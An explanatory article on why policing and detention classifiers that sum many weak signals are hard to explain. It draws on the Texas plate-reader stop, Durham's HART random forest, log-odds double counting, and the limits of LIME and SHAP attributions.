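# Opacity of classifiers that combine many weak signals, and the black box problem in detention and policing

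## Classifiers, scores and the meaning of "black box"

In policing and detention, the black box problem is the difficulty of explaining why software singled out a particular person. Police, border and immigration agencies use programs that gather many small facts about someone, such as the roads they drove or their past arrests, and turn them into one score or warning. An official sees this output and decides whether to stop, search, detain or release the person. Sometimes the agency keeps the program's workings secret. Even when the workings are open, the score may sum thousands of facts that each count for very little, so no short list of reasons would reproduce it.

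A roadside stop in Texas illustrates the problem. In March 2022 a sheriff's deputy pulled over Alek Schott, who was driving home to Houston from a business trip, and told him that his pickup had drifted across the line at the edge of the road. Federal agents had in fact passed on a tip about his travel. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, describe the operation behind such tips, in which cameras record license plates and an algorithm flags vehicles by origin, destination and route. It is unclear whether software or an agent first picked out Schott's pickup. Deputies held him for 76 minutes and found nothing unlawful, and a federal jury later found the stop unconstitutional, according to Texas Public Radio's *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff* (2026).

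The deputy could say little about why Schott was singled out. According to Schott's lawyers in Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the deputy testified that the tip came from a man he knew only as "Kiki". Tau and Burke interviewed eight former officials and read thousands of pages of records, but could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route. If Schott had been given the whole program and an engineer to help him read it, he might still not have had an answer, depending on how such a program calculates its score.

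### From signals to a flag

A classifier is a program that maps a set of recorded facts to a category or a score. Each of these facts is a signal, known in machine learning as a feature.

A hypothetical classifier for vehicles on a border highway uses three signals: a return trip within a day, a rental car, and a back road that skirts a checkpoint. Each signal counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier multiplies each signal by a number called its weight, here 0.9, 0.4 and 1.1 respectively, and adds the results to get a score. A rental car that makes a return trip within a day scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. If it also took the back road, it scores 2.4. The agency picks a threshold, say 2.0, and the program raises a flag for any score above it. A flag is an output that singles out the vehicle for official attention. In this example, the driver is pulled over only if the car also took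 the back road.

The threshold is a policy choice that cannot be settled by data alone. If the agency lowers it to 1.2, officers will probably catch more smugglers, but they will also stop more people on holiday.

When a score is the sum of only three signals, anyone can see the reasons for it. Larger systems lose this property, especially when most of their signals are weak. A weak signal on its own barely changes the probability of whatever the agency wants to predict. A rental car, for example, is a weak signal of smuggling because nearly everyone who rents a car does so for other reasons.

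*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates systems whose rules people write by hand from systems that learn their rules from data. Learning a classifier's weights, or training it, requires past cases with known outcomes. For the highway classifier, these might be earlier stops, each with a record of whether officers found contraband. A common procedure starts with arbitrary weights, scores the past cases, compares the scores with what officers found, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The procedure repeats these steps many times until the changes stop reducing the error, and the developer then fixes the weights. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a learned tool that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its weights were fitted to the county's old child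 welfare records using logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

The 0.4 weight for a rental car came from training rather than from an official's decision, so officials can defend it only by pointing to the data. Those data record what officials did and noticed. The file of highway stops has no entry for contraband in cars that nobody stopped, and if officers used to search some groups of drivers more than others, the weights will reflect that.

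Rystrøm and colleagues call a learned system a "glass box" if experts can inspect its logic and a "black box" if they cannot. They class the Allegheny tool as a glass box because an auditor can look up which variables raise a score. The border between the classes is blurry, though, because much of the difficulty in following a system comes from its size, whether people wrote its rules or a machine learned them. A plain weighted sum with thousands of variables can be too much for a person to follow, and so can thousands of intersecting rules that programmers wrote one by one.

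### What officials decide with a score

The decisions at issue can lead to anything from a few minutes' stop at the roadside to months in a cell. Officers decide whom to stop, search and arrest. Judges and immigration officials decide whether to keep someone in detention or release them. If the person is released, someone also sets the level of supervision, which can range from an occasional appointment to constant tracking.

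The US government's budget office classes an AI system as "high impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security reported 35 high-impact law enforcement uses for 2025. The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. If a flag leads to a tip, and the tip leads a deputy to watch for a traffic violation, an agency could argue that the violation was the basis for the stop and the flag was only background.

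These decisions differ from most automated sorting because the state imposes them by force. Someone turned down by one lender can try another, but a driver signaled by police has to pull over, and a detainee cannot choose a jail that uses a different model. Neither agreed to be scored. Partly for this reason, the state owes them an explanation that a film recommendation service does not owe its users. Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give the people affected reasons for consequential decisions. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, draws the same requirement from political theory, in which authority is legitimate when the people it binds can learn the reasons for its decisions and judge them.

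### Three ways to be a black box

The law professor Frank Pasquale made "black box" a common term in this debate with his book *The Black Box Society* (2015). He used it to mean both a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, and a system whose inner workings nobody outside can see. A network of hidden plate readers fits both senses, since it records where people drive and the drivers learn nothing about what happens to those records.

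Pasquale's second sense of "black box" covers anything obscure, whatever the cause. Rystrøm and colleagues use the term more narrowly, which causes confusion, because a simple but secret formula is a black box by Pasquale's definition and a glass box by theirs. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity by their causes.

Some classifiers are black boxes because a company or state agency keeps their workings secret. Rost's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that anyone with statistical training could assess how it produces its estimates if given access, and that trade secret law prevents this. The remedy is disclosure, by court order if necessary.

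Agencies resist that remedy, and some of their reasons are better than others. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine the two usual ones, trade secrecy and gaming. Trade secrecy is meant to let inventors recover their investment, so it is a weak argument when a government builds its own tool or has already paid a contractor to design one. The gaming argument is that people who know the criteria will adjust their behavior to avoid being flagged. Cofone and Strandburg accept it only under four conditions: the criteria are imperfect proxies for what the agency wants to know, the disclosure concerns things people can change, changing them is easy enough to be worthwhile, and the change improves the score without improving the underlying facts. A list of suspicious routes plausibly meets all four, since a smuggler can take another road. A prior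 conviction fails the second because people can't change it. Publishing how often the flags are wrong would not help a smuggler evade detection.

Some opacity comes from a lack of technical skill, because most people cannot read code or a table of weights. If Allegheny County gave a parent the full list of weights behind the family's score, the parent would learn almost nothing from it. The parent needs an explanation rather than more disclosure, and it could come from an expert witness, an ombudsman with statisticians on staff, or a caseworker who can put the main points into ordinary language. This kind of opacity depends on who is looking, a point that *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws from Burrell. A statistician may understand a model that the officer acting on it does not.

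The last form, **mismatch of scale**, remains after both remedies. Training adjusts a great many weights together to fit the data, and nothing in that process favors a result that a person could put into words. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell's description of a mismatch between optimization over many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Her examples include an e-mail spam filter, so the problem also arises in ordinary technology. It can be called opacity of scale, meaning that even an expert who has the whole model can't reason about it because it has too many parts.

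Amazon had a similar problem with a program for screening job applications. The company had trained it on ten years of résumés, and it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. Amazon owned the code and employed people who could read it. But as Rystrøm and colleagues tell it, the program relied on many weak signals that depended on context, so there was no single biased rule for an auditor to find and remove. Testing revealed the bias. The available remedies for opacity of scale are to test how the model behaves, produce an approximate explanation after the fact, or replace the model with a smaller one.

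*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) holds that adding explanations to a system can address both forms of opacity that do not involve secrecy. That seems too optimistic about opacity of scale. An explanation for the parent in Allegheny translates something an expert already understands, but for a model with opacity of scale there may be no short and complete account to translate, so whoever writes the explanation has to decide what to leave out.

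A single system can have all three problems. A vendor might sell a police department a large neural network (a model that passes signals through many layers of weighted sums) under a confidentiality clause. The public would not be allowed to see it, the department's staff could not understand it, and the vendor's engineers could not explain in a few sentences why it scored one man higher than another. One problem can also hide another. While the Border Patrol's algorithm is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is too complex to understand or just a short list of rules. Either is possible. The agency has its own criteria for suspicious driving, including backcountry roads, rental cars and short trips to the border, but former officials also describe searching license plate data for "patterns of life" and abnormal routes.

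This is one reason to be wary when an agency claims that its software is too complex to explain. Cofone and Strandburg think such claims are exaggerated. The agency or its supplier chose the model, and a model that is easier to understand often performs nearly as well. Even when the model is hard to understand, the agency can publish its objective and describe its training data. They also observe that complex models are hard to game, since nobody can work out which changes would lower the score. An agency that calls its model inscrutable and also warns that disclosure would let criminals outwit it should explain how both can be true.

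Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the case for black-box models is their better performance on material such as images, where simpler models struggle. The old methods were not transparent either, since nobody could inspect an agent's hunch. One former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the plate system was a more sophisticated version of what agents had always done, which was to form a hunch about a vehicle, find a legal ground such as speeding, and pull it over. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) grants that human decisions are opaque too, but adds that institutions have long worked to understand how people go wrong and to build safeguards against it, while the equivalent work on algorithms is at an earlier stage.

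### Transparent, interpretable, explained, justified

People who call for an end to black boxes may want any of four different things.

A system is transparent if outsiders can inspect it, and interpretable if a person can follow it from input to output. A decision is explained when someone has given a true account of how it came about, and justified when there are good enough reasons for it. Transparency and interpretability describe the software, while explanation and justification describe what officials do with it. Almost any of the four can exist without the others.

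An agency that publishes a neural network with a million weights is being transparent, but the network is still not interpretable, while a five-line checklist in a sealed file is interpretable but not transparent. An explanation can also be untrue. The reporter Joseph Cox recounts in WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that an officer in Montana told a driver his license plate was partly obstructed, when the police had received a tip from a Border Patrol official who had analyzed the man's finances and criminal history.

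The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it is the easiest to overlook. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts the distinction that an explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. If the deputy had told Schott the truth, that federal agents noticed an overnight trip to a town near the border and asked for a stop, Schott would have had an explanation. He could then have replied that thousands of people make such trips for work, and the deputy would have needed to justify the stop.

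A jail can have a good reason to use a model even if nobody can explain its individual scores. For example, the model might recommend who can safely go home before trial, and years of follow-up might show that it makes fewer mistakes than the judges did. Defenders of opaque tools rely on this kind of evidence, and it matters. But it concerns the tool's record across everyone it scores, while a man kept in jail is asking about his own case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the related point that the information needed to justify using a model on a whole population may be very different from what one person needs to understand a decision and act on it. Some information could help the man without explaining his score. If the model was very unsure about his case, knowing that could help him argue for release.

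## How thousands of weak signals become one score

An agency that wants to state how sure a model is about one man needs a score it can convert into a probability. Many classifiers produce such a score by adding up evidence in log-odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability, p, divided by the probability that it will not happen, 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds are negative for probabilities below 50% and positive for those above it.

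This scale is convenient because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Alan Turing used the same arithmetic at Bletchley Park during the Second World War to weigh clues about the settings of the German navy's Enigma machines. A classifier that works this way follows one formula:

log-odds = base-rate term + sum of the weights of the signals present

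The base rate is the share of the screened population for whom the predicted outcome is true. The base-rate term is that share expressed in log-odds, and it is the score before the program counts any signals.

### An invented case with 200 signals

Suppose a border agency screens travelers for smuggling, and 1% of them are smugglers. The base-rate term is ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. One traveler's file contains 200 signals: 120 with a weight of +0.06 each (such as a late fuel stop or a new phone number) and 80 with a weight of −0.02 each (such as a long-held job). The positive signals add 7.2 to the base-rate term and the negative ones subtract 1.6, so the total is about +1.0. Converting this to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^−1.0), or about 73%.

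No signal in the file changes the odds much by itself. A weight of 0.06 multiplies the odds by about 1.06, so a traveler whose only signal was the late fuel stop would go from a 1% chance of being a smuggler to a 1.06% chance, and nobody would stop a car over that difference. But 120 such signals together multiply the odds by more than 1,300, and the 80 signals that lower the odds only cut the result to a fifth.

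This reasoning is sound as long as the signals are independent. Of every hundred travelers with the same total, about 73 would be smugglers. The main attraction of combining weak signals is that the agency could find these smugglers using facts that no officer would have thought worth recording.

### Counting one fact ten times

Independence here means that, among smugglers, having one signal does not make another more or less likely, and that the same is true among everyone else. Signals drawn from files about people rarely meet this condition. For example, a single arrest can appear in the local force's records, a regional database, a federal database and a data broker's report. If a developer links all four to the classifier, that one arrest becomes four signals.

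Suppose the traveler's 120 positive signals are 12 facts, each recorded ten times. Each fact should count only once, at its weight of 0.06, so the positive evidence should add up to 0.72 instead of 7.2.

| | 120 separate facts | 12 facts, each recorded ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate term | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Evidence for smuggling | +7.2 | +0.72 |
| Evidence against | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Total log-odds | +1.0 | −5.5 |
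| Probability | about 73% | about 0.4% |

The classifier has put the chance that the traveler is a smuggler at almost three in four, but the correct figure is below the base rate.

An auditor who inspected the 120 signals one at a time would not discover this. Each would pass, because people with that signal do have odds about 6% higher than people without it. The mistake is in how the signals relate to each other, so the auditor would have to compare them with each other to find it, and 120 signals form 7,140 pairs.

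*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on assessing whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates double counting with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. The model's developers acknowledge this risk but still treat its indicators as independent, for reasons that would be familiar to anyone who builds classifiers. Assuming independence keeps the calculation manageable, correlations are hard to specify, and every extra number in a model raises the risk of overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the data that will not recur.

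How much the copies distort the score depends on how the classifier learned its weights. The naive Bayesian classifier, a simple and common method, evaluates each signal separately and assumes the signals are independent. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) shows that if one signal perfectly duplicates another, the method counts the same evidence twice. Yet it often sorts cases well even when signals clearly depend on each other, which the paper calls "intriguing". One likely reason is that sorting only requires the score to fall on the correct side of a threshold. If the copies inflate everyone's evidence in similar proportion, the riskiest people may still get the highest scores. But each person's estimated probability can be far off, which matters if a judge is given a figure such as 73%.

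Logistic regression, the method behind the Allegheny County tool, fits all the weights together and avoids the simplest form of the problem. If ten copies of a fact always appear together in the training data, their weights will add up to roughly the weight a single copy would get. But the data don't determine how that total is divided among the copies. Ten weights of 0.006 predict exactly as well as one of +0.50, one of −0.44 and eight of zero. An auditor who saw the −0.44 might conclude that an arrest record counts in a person's favor. And if one database stops copying records from another, the weights will no longer cancel out, so some people's scores will jump although nothing about them has changed.

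### A spam filter with every weight on view

The spam filter in Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* shows how little a complete list of weights can reveal. The filter has a weight for each of the 1,899 words in its vocabulary. These weights are not in log-odds, but the filter adds them up in the same way.

Burrell tried the filter on a well-known kind of fraud, in which a stranger writes from Nigeria to offer a share of a fortune. People who recognize this fraud know its plot, and most of them would pick out the word "Nigeria". In the filter, "Nigeria" had a weight near zero, while "our" had a weight of 0.50. The filter marked the message as spam, but removing the mention of money and the word "please" reversed the result, even though a human reader would still have seen the fraud.

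Anyone can read all 1,899 weights and check the sum with a calculator, but the weights are not the kind of reasons people usually give. The word "our" is no reason to think that a message is fraudulent, and it raises the score only because it appeared more often in the spam used for training, once the fitting procedure had taken the other words into account.

### Signals that are sums of other signals

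Some classifiers first compress the recorded facts into a smaller set of numbers, then apply weights to those numbers, which are harder to describe than words in an e-mail.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used this approach in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013) to predict private traits from Facebook Likes, which users click to show that they enjoy a page. Their data covered 58,466 American volunteers and 55,814 different Likes. They put these in a table with a row for each person and a column for each Like, and entered 1 where the person had clicked and 0 elsewhere. The average person had 170 Likes, so about 99.7% of the table was zeros.

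Kosinski and colleagues then compressed the 55,814 columns into 100 using singular value decomposition. This method finds the weighted sum of Likes that best reconstructs the table, then the one that best reconstructs what remains, and so on. Each sum is a derived dimension, and each person gets a value on all 100. For most traits, they fed all 100 values into a regression. For traits with data on fewer people, such as sexual orientation and drug use, they kept only 30 dimensions.

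Given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. The figure was 95% for African American and white users, and 88% for gay and straight men. Telling two such people apart is easier than identifying individuals in a large group. Only about 4% of the men in the data listed themselves as interested solely in men, so a list of everyone the model scored as probably gay could still have contained many straight men.

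Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had Liked explicitly gay pages, so the model had to rely on popular pages that each carried a little information, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though Kosinski and colleagues saw no obvious connection between the two. They warned that governments could draw similar inferences from browsing histories, search queries and purchase records without people noticing.

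A derived dimension usually has no everyday name, because singular value decomposition selects dimensions only by how well they help rebuild the table. A mixture of thousands of Likes, some with positive weights and some with negative, may do that better than any concept people have a word for. An analyst can look at the Likes with the largest weights and suggest a label, perhaps "teenage pop culture", but the label leaves out the thousands of smaller weights that also contribute to a person's value on the dimension.

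The dimensions are also partly arbitrary. A surveyor can describe a position by its distance north and east of a landmark, or use axes turned by 30 degrees, and the position is the same. Similarly, an analyst could replace the 100 dimensions with 100 different mixtures of them, adjust the regression weights to match, and get identical predictions. Neither set is more real than the other, so there may be no good answer to what dimension 37 stands for.

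If an agency did this with license plate cameras instead of Likes, a driver might score high on dimension 37, which adds a little for each of 3,000 cameras and subtracts a little for 2,000 others. Even if the agency disclosed this truthfully, the driver would have no specific claim to dispute.

Some multiplication can undo the compression. Each dimension is a sum of Likes and the score is a sum of dimensions, so the score is also a sum of Likes, with a single weight for each one. But this brings back a list of 55,814 weights. Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, call this kind of compression a "dubious" way to make models easier to explain, and report that it often makes predictions worse.

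### Why the largest weights explain so little

Most people would read the top of a list that long. Kosinski and colleagues did something similar when they reported the best predictors for each trait. This can mislead for data like theirs, because the signals with the largest weights are often very rare. For example, a signal with a weight of 2.0 that occurs in one file in 10,000 does not affect the other 9,999 scores.

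Moeyersoms and colleagues compared ways of ranking the signals in a model that predicts who will be interested in a luxury retailer. The signals are several million web addresses, each counting as 1 if a person has visited it. The researchers ranked the addresses by weight, kept only the top of the list, set every other signal to zero, and counted how many of the people the model had selected still scored above the threshold. They repeated the test with rankings that also considered how often each address appeared in people's histories. At almost any length of list, ranking by weight alone kept only about half as many people above the threshold.

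The top addresses in each list show why. Dior and Christian Louboutin had weights among the ten largest, as one might expect for a luxury shop, but dropped out of the top ten when the ranking included frequency. The site ebay.com was 17th by weight, with 0.17% of the total. In one of the rankings that included frequency, it came first with 7% of the total importance, about 40 times its share by weight. It is a weaker sign of interest in luxury goods, but far more people visit it.

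The better rankings came from working out which signals mattered for each person and adding up the results, an idea related to attribution. But even a good ranking describes how the model behaves across everyone it scores, so it may not explain one person's score. A customer who has never visited eBay would learn nothing from seeing it at the top of the ranking. Nor would a driver who owns their car learn anything from being told that a rental car is the most important signal in a border agency's model.

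### When signals change each other's meaning

In all these models, a signal has the same weight for everyone. That makes them easy to calculate but not always accurate, because the meaning of a fact can depend on other facts. Statisticians call this an interaction.

The highway classifier gave 0.4 for a rental car and 0.9 for a return trip within a day. Suppose the records show that people who do both are mostly tourists on a day out. The developer could then add a weight of −1.0 that applies only when both signals are present. A tourist's score would fall from 1.3 to 0.3. Renting a car would now lower the score by 0.6 for drivers who return within a day and raise it by 0.4 for those who don't. Whether renting a car counts against a driver would therefore depend on the rest of the driver's file.

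One interaction is easy to explain, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly as signals are added. Three signals form three pairs. The 200 signals in the smuggling case form 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million groups of three, and the 1,899 words in Burrell's filter form 1.8 million pairs. No developer could go through these by hand. Some learning methods find interactions in the data without anyone listing them beforehand, which can make a model with few signals as hard to follow as one with thousands.

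### HART: 34 signals and 4.2 million decision points

Durham Constabulary, a police force in northeast England, used a tool of this kind, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), on people it had arrested. HART forecast whether a suspect would commit a serious offense such as robbery or murder within two years (high risk), only lesser offenses (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Suspects rated moderate risk could join a rehabilitation program called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it, but those rated high risk could not join. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, the force made 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021.

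The thesis *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) tests HART on 14,882 custody cases from 2013. Sheena Urwin worked for the force and helped to introduce the tool. HART used only 34 signals. They included age, sex, postcode area and the current charge, but most concerned the suspect's record, such as the number of previous violent offenses or the age at first arrest for drugs.

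HART was a random forest, which NIJ's *What Is Random Forest Modeling?* (2013) describes as hundreds of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of branching questions. The first might be whether the suspect is under 25. The next might be the number of previous arrests for younger suspects, and the years since the last arrest for older ones. Every branch ends in a forecast. To build HART, a computer grew 509 such trees from about 104,000 past custody cases, using a random selection of cases and signals for each tree. For a new suspect, each tree produces a forecast of high, moderate or low risk, and the most common one becomes HART's forecast.

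Signals interact in this design because a question applies only to suspects whose earlier answers led to it. The same number of past arrests can therefore push toward different forecasts in different parts of the same tree. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) puts the total at more than 4.2 million decision points, each dependent on those before it, or over 8,000 per tree. Reading one decision point per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 146 days to read them all.

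If the trees branch evenly, each suspect passes through only about 13 questions per tree, or some 6,600 in all. A printout of them would be a complete and true account of the forecast, but a defense lawyer could do little with it. Oswald and colleagues, who include Urwin and the model's developer Geoffrey Barnes, accept that even if the force published every detail, understanding it would take an enormous amount of work. HART is thus a clear case of opacity of scale, though the number of signals is not the cause. There was also secrecy in practice. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, describe HART as proprietary and know of no public copy of its code.

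The signals also overlap heavily. One earlier arrest for wounding would change eight of the 34 signals, raising the counts of all offenses, violent offenses, serious offenses and times in custody, and resetting the number of years since the last of each. Each question in a tree divides a group that earlier questions have already sorted, so a forest does not add these signals up as a naive Bayesian classifier would. But different trees can use the same arrest through different signals, so its influence on the forecast is spread across the model and hard to total.

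A reader also cannot assume that a given signal always moves the score in the same direction. In Urwin's test, 41% of the suspects forecast as low risk were under arrest for violence, compared with 27% of the moderate group and 34% of the high group. She suggests that many of the low-risk cases were minor assaults, often in the home. Previous drug offenses were most common in the moderate group, perhaps because people with addictions offend often but seldom seriously. These group averages do not isolate the effect of any one signal, but they suggest that a simple rule such as "violence raises the score" would describe the model badly.

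One signal was the number of intelligence reports police held on the suspect, whether or not anyone had checked them. The average was under 2 for suspects forecast as low risk and 71 for those forecast as high risk. Another was a set of neighborhood profiles that the force bought from the credit company Experian. Unlike the dimensions in the Facebook study, these profiles had names. Fair Trials lists "Disconnected Youth" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope" among them, and the second describes "multi-cultural" families in cramped flats. Such names make a signal easier to talk about, but they can do so by attaching a stereotype to everyone in a postcode.

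The final label does not show how close the vote was. Urwin ran the model on a suspect from 2013 and got 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so the forecast was "low" by two votes out of 509. Police later arrested this suspect for arson and grievous bodily harm, and the forecast counted as a dangerous error in the test, although a court found the suspect not guilty. In another case, 454 trees voted "low", and that forecast also counted as a dangerous error after an arrest for rape that led to no charge. In these results, an arrest alone can count as a "serious offense".

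The votes also can't be read as probabilities, because the designers decided that missing a dangerous suspect was worse than overestimating a harmless one, and they built the trees to reflect this. As a result, HART put more people in the high-risk group than would go on to offend seriously, which someone who sees only the word "high" can't know. Among those it forecast as high risk in the 2013 data, about 34% had a serious offense recorded in the next two years and 12% had no offense at all. In the low-risk group, only 2.4% had a serious one.

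Overall, HART put 62.8% of the 2013 cases in the correct category. Forecasting "moderate" for everybody would have been right in 48% of them. Fair Trials cites a later accuracy of 53.8%, which is only slightly better than that baseline if later years were similar. It compares the 53.8% to flipping a coin, but the "moderate" baseline is a better comparison because picking at random among three categories would be right a third of the time. The force stopped using HART in 2021, citing the resources needed to keep the model up to date and under proper oversight.

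Its designers saw the complexity as an advantage. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes asks readers to imagine holding all these variables in their head and making all the connections before deciding, and says, "Our minds simply can't do it." This is a fair argument for using a computer, and Kent and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies to support their view that risk tools are generally more accurate than unaided judgment. But Barnes does not mention there that the same limit prevents anyone from checking the decision by holding all the connections in mind. Whether a forecast needs so many connections is a separate question.

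### Why people cannot follow the sum

People can keep only a handful of separate items in mind at once. A custody officer can weigh together a suspect's age, the current charge, a recent conviction and perhaps one or two other things. With 200 signals, the officer has to group them or ignore most of them, and the classifier does neither. Writing everything down helps with the arithmetic but doesn't give the officer a sense of why the total came out as it did.

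People get around this limit partly by thinking in types and stories. Urwin, drawing on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes how officers may judge a suspect by resemblance to a familiar kind of person and neglect the base rate. They also fit the available facts into a coherent story, which can be plausible without being probable. A man who rents a car, crosses the border for three hours and comes home by a back road sounds like a smuggler because each detail supports the next. An additive model doesn't measure this coherence, so it would give the same score to details that made no sense together if they had the same weights.

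Conversely, someone who sees a high score will look for a story that fits it, and a file with 200 signals nearly always contains enough material for one. The late fuel stop and the new phone number suggest a man trying to avoid detection. In the smuggling case, someone could tell that story just as convincingly about the traveler whose real risk was 0.4%.

In 2016, Urwin had custody officers make their own forecasts for 888 suspects without seeing HART's. The officers and the model agreed in 56% of cases. Officers chose "moderate" for almost two-thirds of suspects and seldom chose "high". When HART's forecast was "high", theirs matched it only about 10% of the time. Urwin's study did not measure whose forecasts were right, so the officers may have overlooked something or the model may have overestimated the danger. The results suggest that officers could not have predicted the model's output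 by thinking about the suspect in their usual way.

No single fact decides the outcome. When a court asks an officer why a driver looked suspicious, it expects an answer such as "he matched the description" or "I could smell cannabis", a fact without which there would have been no stop. The 200-signal file has no such fact. Deleting the late fuel stop would lower the probability from 73% to 72%, and so would deleting any one of the other 119 positive signals. An officer who tells the driver he was stopped because of the fuel stop has probably chosen that signal because it makes the best story, since each of the others contributed just as much.

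## Explanations that list the most important signals

Software can pick the reasons for a score by a fixed procedure, rather than by intuition, as an officer does when he blames the fuel stop. The result is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. An explanation that divides the score among the signals is called an attribution. The reader usually sees a short ranked list, such as the ten signals that raised the score most, with a number beside each. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods.

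### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. An analyst who uses it needs to be able to run the model but not to see inside it. To explain one suspect's HART forecast, for example, the analyst would take these steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the suspect's file, blanking out a random selection of signals in each.
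2. Run every copy through HART and record the result, such as the share of trees that vote "high".
3. Count the copies that closely resemble the real file more heavily than the others.
4. Choose a small number of signals, perhaps ten, and find the weighted sum of those ten that best reproduces the recorded results.

The weights in that small sum are the explanation. The method assumes that even a complicated model behaves roughly like a simple sum on files that differ only a little from the suspect's.

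The limit of ten is there to help the reader and doesn't depend on how many signals the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the signals a model relies on. It recovered more than 90% of them, but they had built the test models to use at most ten signals in any one case. They accept that nobody could be expected to follow a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of signals.

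### SHAP: sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time. Each newcomer changes the total by some amount, which may depend on who is already there. Shapley's rule pays each member the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the signals are the members and the score is the earnings:

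φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for signal i, and n is the number of signals. The sum runs over every group S that leaves out signal i. v(S) is the model's average score when only the signals in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that score when signal i is added. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the group S comes before i.

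With two signals, the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. Take the highway classifier in which a rental car adds 0.4, a return trip within a day adds 0.9, and the two together bring a further −1.0. A tourist with both signals scores 0.3, and a driver with neither scores 0. If "unknown" means "absent", the two possible orders give:

| Order | Rental car changes the score by | Return trip changes the score by |
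|---|---|---|
| Rental car first | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Return trip first | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Average (the attribution) | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The attributions add up to 0.3, as they should. But the tourist would learn that the rental car lowered the score by 0.1, which is not its effect in either order. The same trip in their own car would have scored 0.9 instead of 0.3, so the rental lowered the score by 0.6.

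Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley's rule meets three conditions when dividing a score among signals. The parts must add up to the score, a missing signal must get nothing, and a signal's share must not fall if the model changes so that the signal counts for more whatever the other signals are. This is the main argument for preferring SHAP to LIME, whose usual settings can break the first or third condition. The guarantee holds only once someone has defined v(S), and there are several ways to define it.

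If the model is a plain weighted sum and the missing signals are filled in independently of the known ones, the formula shrinks to:

φᵢ = weight of signal i × (the person's value − the average value)

Suppose 30% of cars on the highway are rentals and the rental signal has a weight of 0.4. A driver in a rental car gets an attribution of 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.28 for that signal, and a driver who owns their car gets 0.4 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.12. Each driver's attributions for all the signals add up to the difference between their score and the average score.

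Other models need more computation because the number of groups of signals doubles with every added signal, reaching about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for 200 signals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as signals are added. Decision trees have a faster exact method, but for most other models the software estimates the answer from a random sample of groups.

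### Ten reasons out of 120

Suppose the border agency must send the traveler with 200 signals a notice listing the ten main reasons for his 73% score. Each of the 120 signals against him contributes 0.06 compared with an empty file, so the ten listed signals contribute 0.6 out of 7.2, or about 8% of the evidence against him.

Every line of the notice would be accurate, but the notice would leave out 92% of the evidence against him. If all ten listed signals were removed from his file, his probability of being a smuggler would fall only from 73% to 60%, which is still more likely than not. A traveler with those ten signals and no others would have a probability of 1.8%, which is too low to get anyone stopped.

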